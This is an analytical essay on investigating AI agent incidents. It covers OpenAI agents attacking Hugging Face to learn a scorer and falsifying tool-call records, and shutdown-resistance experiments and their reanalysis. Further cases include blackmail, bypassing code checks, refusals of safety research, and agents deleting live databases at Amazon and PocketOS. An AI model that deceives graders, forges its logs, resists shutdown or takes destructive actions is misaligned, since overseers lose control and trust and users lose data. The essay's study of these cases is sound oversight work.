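On the first visit, from the evening of 29 July to 31 July, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts. They requested and received about 200 more, along with the full contents of the main message board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities used. Such a search is good at finding agents that carried out the attack, but it can miss those that helped to organise it in other ways or saw it and stayed out.

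The investigators told OpenAI what broader data they would need to be sure they had the whole story. They also offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI accepted because the data would take a long time to assemble.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found transcripts for only three of these, though OpenAI later found six. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back.

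For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, whatever they had done there. This time the investigators could trace 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. They estimate that they had transcripts covering a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

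The new transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified their own records. They also found that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If the investigation had ended after the two planned days, the report would have contained neither fact. OpenAI deserves credit because its own test helped to show that its first selection was inadequate, but each extension of the investigation depended on an invitation.

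The falsified records are a serious problem for investigators, who rely on tool calls to show what an agent did. In at least 96 of these transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had made the record of a tool call differ from what happened, in some cases by appearing to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a successful falsification would be hard to detect.

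Most of the transcripts also lacked some activity, often because the agent's working environment had been reset, and some ended too early. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out. They also had to estimate when each action took place, because OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times soon enough. In their checks, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

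### Delegating the analysis to a participant

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could not have read them in six days. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked as much of this analysis as they could and had to rely on the rest without checking it. They also ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving humans, but did not have time to read much of the analysis from a few of these searches.

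Some of the errors were ordinary. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators were more concerned that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh because the attacker had obtained approval from the message board, but that approval had come from other agents.

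This resembles the failure of Anthropic's monitor, which had accepted Mythos 5's claim that the internet was simulated. There was an additional concern here because copies of Sol had taken part in the attack and cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was out of bounds. The investigators did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. They expect its summaries to be too charitable about the agents' deception and perhaps to exaggerate how well the agents worked together. These biases would distort the findings in different directions, so readers can't simply correct for them.

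A second model could have reread a sample of the transcripts. OpenAI might have refused to send them to a competitor such as Anthropic, but an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, could have run on OpenAI's machines. The report does not say whether the investigators considered this or were allowed to do it.

### What the agents wanted

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer for their exercises worked, so that they could deceive it. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any exercise. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and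 the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

This conclusion is based on 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Sol recorded every motive each agent had expressed, then judged which was the main one. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they describe their answers to all the main questions as preliminary. Since most agents evidently had both motives, the claim that one mattered more depends heavily on Sol's judgement. There is stronger evidence that the agents already had the answers, which makes simple theft a poor explanation.

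The investigators found "strong evidence" that agents often recognised in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules, and found no case of an agent deciding that the attack was an intended part of the exercise. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. The search for signs that agents knew the attack was out of scope covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, but if the finding holds, the agents' behaviour was misalignment rather than a mistake.

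All of this relies on the chain of thought, which had misled Anthropic in July. Without HPIM, the investigators could not rerun the attack with a solvable task or a clearer rule to test whether the desire to understand the scorer was really driving the agents. The chain of thought is stronger evidence for their finding about what the agents knew. Mythos 5 had written excuses for its conduct, whereas these agents wrote that they were exceeding their instructions, and it is hard to see why they would write that unless they believed it.

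Agents frequently planned ways around automated security checks but seldom wrote about deceiving people, and the clearest exceptions involved Hugging Face and other outside targets. The investigators caution that their searches could have missed stronger examples. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, summarising an opinion piece in the *Guardian*, reported that the agents had hidden their behaviour from OpenAI's "human workers", but the passages it quotes mention only the automated scorer. An error like this makes the model look worse than the evidence does, and a company's right to redact does not protect against it.

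### Was it independent?

METR has gone some way to remove the usual worry about hired experts, which is their fee. It relies on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, and its policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't resolve. Its standard policy is to take no payment for independent assessments, though it accepts free credits for using the companies' models. METR spent OpenAI's credits on the investigation itself, so they were not income in the usual sense. But they may have influenced the choice of Sol as the analyst, and without them METR would have had to find about $400,000 elsewhere.

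METR also depends on companies for access, and it has gradually become more open about what they remove in return. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for its gpt-oss models, it stated that a nondisclosure agreement had required it to submit the review for OpenAI's approval. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato, a member of its staff, publicly listed what METR had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. The first page of the Hugging Face report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the text points out, but readers cannot check this themselves.

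Disclosure can't show what an investigator chose not to write. METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. The METR and Redwood investigators at OpenAI similarly admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by knowing that a difficult experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They stand by their conclusions, and few investigators would be so candid. But their admission is also the best evidence for their critics, because it shows that the prospect of future access influenced the text without OpenAI having to remove anything.

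The investigators thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent". They pointed out that OpenAI had brought them in while its own inquiry was under way, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and made its staff available during a busy period. It had also raised the limits on their use of Sol when they asked.

Many readers disagreed. One commented on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* that the work "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact the text and decline to invite the investigators next time. That reader praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Another thought the team was far too small and objected to the use of Sol, which they said would be disastrous if models really were scheming together.

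One commenter argued that METR should have publicly withdrawn because the agents had already been coordinating before the main period of the investigation, and the investigators did not have the transcripts that would show how this began. Another added that METR had some leverage, since OpenAI had already announced the assessment. The objection about missing transcripts has some merit. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and it showed an agent discovering a message board that others were already using. But OpenAI says it wiped that board on 6 July, and the investigators did have the transcript of the agent that founded the main board two days later. They could therefore explain how this group formed, but not why OpenAI's agents kept forming such groups.

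Withdrawing would also have left the public with only the company's account. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and the investigators had neither seen it beforehand nor checked its claims. Threatening to withdraw might have been more useful, particularly in early August, when the investigators offered to proceed without the broader data and OpenAI accepted. They got most of that data two weeks later, after measuring how much they had been missing.

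Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI raised a more basic objection in their *Guardian* piece. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal investigator who can compel evidence and would work with outside experts such as METR.

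## The dispute over why models resist shutdown

Researchers who don't work for a model's developer also have expectations and incentives. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that some models had disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, ran a similar experiment and traced the behaviour to conflicting instructions. The two teams agree on most of what the models did, but disagree about what that behaviour shows.

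### Palisade's experiments

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Palisade Research, 2025) described a test in which a model worked through easy maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer was going to shut down. The model could let this happen, or it could disable the shutdown script and finish the problems. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported 30 for OpenAI's codex-mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

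Nobody had told the models to accept shutdown in those runs. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", the Claude and Gemini models complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the script. Commenters objected that the models had conflicting orders, since a model that shuts down can't finish its problems. Palisade then wrote four clearer prompts, the strongest of which gave allowing shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs with an instruction to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

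Palisade had also changed the set-up in ways that increased resistance, mainly by moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt. OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt more weight, so the move should have made them more obedient. Palisade could not explain why resistance increased instead.

Palisade made two further changes to test for a survival motive. When it warned the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again", every model resisted substantially more. When it wrote "the machine" instead of "yourself" in the instruction, o3 resisted less but the others did not. Palisade was cautious about the first result because the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction, and a member of its team wrote in the comments that a survival drive was not a good explanation of what they had seen.

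The models often said they had disabled the script so they could finish the task. But one claimed that its instructions were to override the shutdown, when they were to allow it. OpenAI does not show users its models' chains of thought, so Palisade could not read what the models had written before they acted.

### The reanalysis at Google DeepMind

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, started with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning they could read. They rebuilt the test from Palisade's transcripts so that asking for the next problem triggered the shutdown, and they counted a run as compliant only if Gemini asked for it straight away. Without any instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. In most of the others it tried something else, such as submitting its answers early, saving its work or reading the shutdown script. Palisade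 counted only successful sabotage, which is probably the main reason it reported much less resistance from Gemini.

Gemini's reasoning suggested that it often took the shutdown message for part of a puzzle. Because the maths was trivial and the message was dramatic, its reasoning raised the possibility that the real test was to get round the shutdown. This idea appeared in 89% of the runs in which Gemini was told to comply and did not. Gemini itself classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample. In those runs, its reasoning also mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress.

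The researchers then told Gemini that shutdown took precedence over everything else and that it should keep asking for problems. It complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time they warned that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same prompts stopped all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

Gemini had sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by issuing no more commands, which the strict measure counted as a failure. Some of the improvement with the clearer prompt therefore came from explaining how to comply rather than from reducing resistance.

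A separate control experiment is better evidence against a survival drive. The researchers used the original instructions again but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. A model that valued its own survival would have had just as much reason to resist at that point.

### Palisade's later results

Palisade later tested 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results, which the table shows alongside the earlier ones. The two right-hand columns use different measures, so only the changes from row to row are comparable.

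| What the model was told | Palisade: model avoided shutdown | Rajamanoharan and Nanda: model did not comply at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about accepting shutdown | First runs: o3 79%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%. Later study: 88–95% for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 93% |
| To allow shutdown | Later study: GPT-5 0%, o3 2%, Grok 4 72% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 16% |
| To allow it even at the expense of the task | July 2025: codex-mini 47%. Later study: Grok 4 67% | Tested with Palisade's prompts, but no rate published |
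| That shutdown took priority over everything else | Later study: Grok 4 2% | 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini |
| That the model itself would be lost | July 2025: a substantial rise in every model tested | Still 0% for all three, with the priority instruction in place |

Both teams found that clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and confirmed that those prompts worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. Thorstad points out that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, one of 13 models, and that the task involved no serious harm. This reading supports Thorstad's broader argument that such experiments give little reason to fear an AI catastrophe.

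### What remains disputed

Both teams think the models resisted shutdown mainly because they were trying to finish the task, not because of a survival drive. They disagree about how much a successful prompt explains. Palisade's staff argue that with enough searching, a researcher can find a prompt that removes or produces almost any behaviour, so readers need to know how hard each team looked. They say they found shutdown resistance on about their second attempt. Rajamanoharan and Nanda revised their prompt after watching Gemini fail, but then used the same wording on o3 and o4-mini, which makes it less likely that they had tailored it to one model.

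A commenter on the reanalysis thought "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. The commenter argued that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence, and that the models had apparently worked this out. A prompt can forbid one harmful shortcut, the commenter added, but nobody can list them all in advance. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the problem is manageable if people can set a model's priorities in plain language. The researcher was more worried about a model with a lasting goal of its own, and said this experiment was no longer evidence of one.

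The experiment can't show whether the models have a weak preference for survival. Once a prompt has reduced resistance to zero, the threat of replacement would affect the results only if it outweighed a very clear order. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference is possible. A better test would use a prompt that leaves resistance at, say, 30%, and check whether the threat raises it.

Another commenter on Palisade's report suggested that the models act as if a hidden grader from their training were still scoring them. This commenter rewrote the prompt to award the model points for allowing the shutdown. Adding that the model would never run again did not noticeably increase resistance, which is what the grader explanation predicts. A year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how a real scorer worked.

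### What each side had to gain

Palisade Research campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and depends on donations. In its fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade reported that it had about seven months of funding left and an offer of matching grants of up to $1,133,000. The appeal presents the shutdown experiments as a major achievement, lists the newspapers that covered them and quotes a congressman who cited Palisade's work in a hearing. It says that models disabled shutdown scripts even when told not to, but leaves out how much less often they did so when the instructions were clearer. The research report was more careful. It included the prompts that reduced resistance, and Palisade released its code and transcripts.

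Google sells access to Gemini, one of the models Palisade named. If unclear instructions caused the behaviour, whoever writes the prompt has to fix it, and Google may not have to retrain the model. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda chose a measure that made Gemini look worse than Palisade's had, and their explanation also cleared two of a competitor's models. They still considered the behaviour a real accident risk. Both teams published better experiments than their incentives alone would suggest.

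### Mistakes, misalignment and model forensics

*Model Incrimination* (2026) presents a general method, which its researchers also call model forensics, for investigating this kind of dispute. They distinguish misalignment, where the model knew it was violating the user's intent, from a mistake, where it caused harm without realising it. Anthropic asks a similar question when its audits find a model misbehaving.

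The distinction between a mistake and misalignment depends on what the model knew, which is often unclear. If Gemini took the shutdown message for a puzzle, it made a mistake. Some of the OpenAI models admitted afterwards that they had disobeyed, which suggests misalignment, but only if their accounts are reliable. The definitions also deal poorly with recklessness. Mythos 5 noticed signs that its target was real and carried on, and Anthropic first cleared it but later found it misaligned.

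Behaviour alone can't settle the matter, because many motives can produce the same action. Some of those motives would not occur to a person, and a model may not have a single coherent motive. Its stated reasons can also mislead. In *Why did my model do that*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, advised by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, studied why the model Kimi K2.5 sometimes warned investors about a company's surveillance work when it was supposed to be improving a funding pitch. Removing the ethically troubling details cut the warnings from 65% of runs to 35%, the largest effect of any single change, although ethics was not the reason the model gave most often. Some other factors made no difference until the researchers had removed the stronger ones, so changing one factor at a time would have missed them.

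The researchers behind the forensic method have collected ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. The shutdown experiment is one of them. Three others show how much the explanations vary:

- Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. It looked as if the model was protecting its maker. Anthropic found that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection (hostile text planted to hijack a model) and was ignoring it, as it had been trained to.
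- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Claude 4.5 models were reluctant to help with some safety research, including work on reducing self-preservation in AI. Anthropic looked into similar refusals by Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the model may have suspected an attempt to trick it into breaking its rules.
- Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it in 86% of runs of one experiment. The prompt had told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. Without that line, the rate was 18%.

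Some of these explanations are more reassuring than others. An 18% rate of blackmail still needs explaining, and in the first two cases the developer was explaining its own model's behaviour. In another case on the list, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview acted too aggressively because it was too eager to finish the user's task, but the company later treated much the same trait in Mythos 5 as an alignment failure. The researchers also picked the ten cases to make a point, so the list can't show how often alarming behaviour has an innocent explanation.

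### How one study tested rival explanations

In *Model Incrimination*, investigators read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about its motive, then change its environment to test what each hypothesis predicts. Nobody can look up the true motive, so the researchers seek agreement among several independent experiments.

In one of their studies, they asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, to add an automatic check to a software library and save the change. The check found many old errors in the code, which blocked the model from saving. Kimi could either do the tedious work of fixing them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work" and claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

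If Kimi was cheating to avoid effort, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate of cheating did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. If Kimi had instead misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have given that answer when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. These results make laziness a much better explanation than misunderstanding.

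The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model trying to hide its cheating should choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the work properly, but Kimi did not. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

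The researchers were right to be cautious about the second finding. Kimi may have recognised a test, or failed to see that the narrow review would hide its shortcut. It may also have been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it. Under their definition, a model can be misaligned without hiding anything, as long as it knowingly acts against the user's wishes.

### The comparison with ape language

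*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) is the best-known criticism of research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they did not work out how often such combinations would appear by chance. Herb Terrace, who had begun as an enthusiast, later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

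Summerfield and colleagues argued that research on AI scheming had too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theories and language that assumed human-like intentions. They warned that people worried about AI may over-interpret its behaviour, especially as a small, close-knit group had written most of the papers. They objected that Palisade's chess study counted unexpected moves as possible hacking, when the model might just have played badly, but they accepted the finding that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

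They also questioned the shutdown tests. If a model is told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better, it may waver between them, and nobody will see that as a sign of a threat to human survival. A model that has to choose between finishing its problems and shutting down faces the same kind of conflict in a more frightening scenario.

The charge of relying on anecdotes doesn't fit the shutdown experiments well, since Palisade repeated its tests and varied the prompts. Palisade does concede that most research of this kind produces only "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something but not much about when or why. The dessert comparison has a more serious weakness, because only one of the two models has disabled an off switch, even though both may be equally confused. A commenter on Palisade's report argued that a model that resists shutdown because it is imitating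 science fiction could be as dangerous as one that wants to survive, if the consequences are the same.

That reply shows why the behaviour matters, but fixing it or predicting when it will recur requires knowing the cause. The Kimi study does much of what Summerfield and colleagues asked for, because it names and tests a mundane alternative explanation. The wider field may still fall short. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of misalignment need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

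### Clearing the guilty and condemning the confused

A coding agent that deletes the program monitoring it may have thought the program was slowing the system down. If so, a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the agent was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the developer will need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

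An investigator who wrongly clears a misaligned model leaves it in use behind a safeguard it can defeat. Investigators may be tempted to clear a model because it took its situation for a puzzle or a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) warns that models say they are in a simulation even when the evidence they have doesn't justify it, and recommends still treating their bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. A low rate of harm can also mislead investigators. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested a model in simulated workplaces and found that when it seldom did harm, this was mostly because it never reached the point of choosing whether to, rather than because it refused.

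Mistaking a model's confusion for deliberate misconduct causes its own problems. The developer may retrain or withdraw a useful product but leave the unclear instruction in place, where it can confuse the next model. False alarms also make people less likely to believe a true one, and sceptics already need a lot of evidence to accept a finding of deliberate misconduct.

The right response depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on the evidence. If wrongly clearing a model would do ten times as much harm as wrongly condemning it, the stronger safeguards are worthwhile once the chance of misalignment exceeds one in 11. Two investigators who agree on that chance could still recommend opposite responses, because a false alarm mostly harms the developer, while missed misalignment may mostly harm strangers.

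## Deployers and vendors judging their own software: Horizon, Amazon and PocketOS

A wrong finding can also harm the people who use the software. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who run local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that the convictions relied on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. Horizon was not an AI system, but the case is far better documented than any AI agent incident. The public inquiry sat for 226 days, heard 298 witnesses and reviewed over 270,000 documents, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*.

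### The Post Office investigates its own branches

Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office usually made the subpostmaster pay the difference. Its own investigators questioned the subpostmaster, and its own lawyers decided whether to prosecute, since organisations in England and Wales can bring private prosecutions. The Post Office was therefore the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor.

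A shortfall could mean theft, a mistake at the counter, or a miscalculation by Horizon. Subpostmasters could not check for a miscalculation because they saw only what their terminals showed them. BTW Media notes that Fujitsu, the vendor, controlled important technical evidence on which the prosecutions depended.

The Post Office should have questioned the number of convictions. Mayer Brown counts only 90 in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The yearly rate then rose about sevenfold. The Post Office assumed Horizon was exposing thefts that had previously gone undetected, but it could instead have been reporting losses that never happened.

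Fujitsu's staff gave evidence that Horizon was sound. One of its engineers, who knew the system as well as anyone, acted as an expert witness in several prosecutions. In July 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had known about bugs and left them out of his statements, and that the Post Office should not use him as a witness again. The engineer later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him. The Post Office stopped using him but did not give the barrister's advice to the people already convicted, whose lawyers obtained it in 2020.

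### The presumption that computers work

The law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. A 1984 statute had required proof that a computer was working properly before a court could rely on its records. As Computer Weekly explains, Parliament dropped this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

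The presumption can be rebutted. The EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, says that if a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the side relying on it has to prove that it worked. But a subpostmaster needed Fujitsu's error records to raise that doubt, and was unlikely to get them without already having grounds to doubt the software.

Courts have a practical reason for some presumption that computers work correctly, because they use phone records and bank statements every day and can't hold a trial about each computer. Computer Weekly reports that the judge in the main Horizon case sees no simple replacement. It also quotes BCS, the professional body for IT, which considers the presumption increasingly unfit for modern use.

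The Ministry of Justice's call for views, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), closed in April 2025. The government does not appear to have published a response, so the presumption still stands. The ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. That distinction would be awkward for agent incidents, because a log of tool calls can look like a mere recording even when the agent has falsified it, as some of the OpenAI agents that METR and Redwood studied had done.

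### Second Sight and the High Court

In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired a small firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight. In its interim report of July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, and the Post Office publicised that finding. The firm also disclosed two bugs that had affected 76 branches. The Fujitsu engineer had told Second Sight about the bugs, which led the barrister to question the engineer's earlier evidence.

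Second Sight then examined individual complaints, but the Post Office would not give it complete prosecution files. The Post Office ended the firm's engagement in March 2015. Second Sight's last report, published the following month, found that the Post Office had often failed to establish why money was missing before demanding repayment or prosecuting. The Post Office paid for this work, much as insurers pay the investigators who examine their customers' claims. Second Sight still reached conclusions that the Post Office disliked, but the Post Office could decide what evidence the firm saw and when its work ended.

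The subpostmasters had to go to court to get further. In a civil case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court ruled in December 2019 that Horizon's bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. The judge called the original version of Horizon "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert or change transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. The claimants' expert could show this largely because the litigation had forced the disclosure of Fujitsu's error records.

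The judgment didn't establish the cause of every shortfall. Parliament quashed the convictions as a group in May 2024. Ministers accepted that this might clear some people who had stolen, which by then seemed a smaller wrong than making hundreds of innocent people wait for individual appeals. The law left out about 100 subpostmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had prosecuted with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (July 2026) reported criticism of the department's slow review of their cases.

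In July 2025 the inquiry published the first volume of its final report, which covers the human cost and compensation. Its chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, put the number of wrongful convictions at around 1,000 and found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. He also concluded that Post Office bosses should have known that Horizon was faulty. BTW Media reports that the other five volumes were still unfinished in July 2026, partly because people facing criticism have the right to respond first. The inquiry has therefore not yet given its full findings on Fujitsu's responsibility. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that police are investigating the company and that a former subpostmaster, Lee Castleton, is suing it.

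### Amazon blames user error

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in December 2025 that was trivial by comparison. A tool that shows customers what they are spending stopped working in one region for 13 hours. Amazon was the deployer, the vendor and the investigator at once. Its engineers had been using Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon also sells.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon responded that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon had written an internal postmortem but published only a short statement, which mentions neither Kiro nor the deletion.

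The two accounts hardly conflict on the facts. Amazon argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool or with manual work. That is true of the permissions, since a person with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but a person might not have done so to fix an ordinary problem. Amazon was comparing the incident with one in which the agent had narrower access, while its critics were comparing it with an engineer doing the work by hand.

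Amazon's explanation is also incomplete. The company told the Financial Times that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Broad permissions explain why the deletion succeeded, but not why the request for authorisation didn't prevent it. The engineer may have approved the request without reading it, or may have turned such requests off. Either would support a finding of user error, and the logs would probably show which happened.

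According to the newspaper's sources, another cause was that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that was normally required. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This fits its view that access was the problem, but it also suggests that the "user error" was partly the fault of whoever designed the approval process.

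*Replication of Agentic Security Events* shows how missing details make it hard to test the reported cause of an incident. The project rebuilds each incident in two versions, with and without the blamed cause, and runs current models in both. One reconstruction covers an agent that deleted Replit customer data in July 2025. Models wiped the records in about half the runs when the tests shared the live database, and in none of 15 runs when they did not, which supports the reported cause. For the Kiro incident, one model caused no harm in 30 repeated runs, and no model tried reproduced a second version. The researchers point out that public accounts of such cases describe the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool outputs that led to it, so they don't conclude that the press was wrong. Without those details, Amazon's own explanation can't be tested either.

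A second episode followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious outages in a week. An internal note prepared for a meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026). The removal may have been an innocent correction. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error spread too far. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* adds that, by Amazon's account, an engineer had acted on inaccurate advice. If an AI tool gave that advice, as headlines at the time suggested, it is hard to call the cause unrelated to AI. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that Amazon then decided to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes, which suggests it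 thought those changes carried extra risk.

### PocketOS and its suppliers

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The Cursor agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a problem with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

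No independent body investigated the PocketOS incident. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, and Railway published its own within days. Cursor and Anthropic, which were best placed to explain the agent's behaviour, do not appear to have published investigations. The table compares Crane's and Railway's accounts with the agent's explanation and an unofficial accident report.

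| Account | Causes it names | What it omits or plays down |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's founder | Cursor's safeguards failed. Railway's tokens were too powerful, its API asked for no confirmation, and it kept backups in the same volume as the data | PocketOS's decision to leave the token where the agent could read it, and to rely on an independent backup that was three months old |
| Railway | The agent misjudged its task and used a token with the maximum access. The API deleted data at once, while the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it | How far the agent was "skipping past" safeguards, when the route it took had none |
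| The agent, when asked afterwards | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and did not check | The token's permissions, the API and the backups |
| The unofficial accident report | Weaknesses that existed before the agent arrived, which it exploited at machine speed | Why the model chose to delete anything |

Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, said that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that customers could choose tokens limited to one project and even one environment. Crane was therefore partly wrong, though Abdelwahab conceded that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest choice gave too much access. The reply does not show that tokens could be limited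 to a single operation, such as adding a web domain, which was all PocketOS had wanted.

Crane published before the outcome was known. About 30 hours after the deletion, three months of reservations were missing and Railway still could not say whether it could recover them. Railway later recovered everything from separate disaster backups and changed the API so that deletions can be undone for 48 hours.

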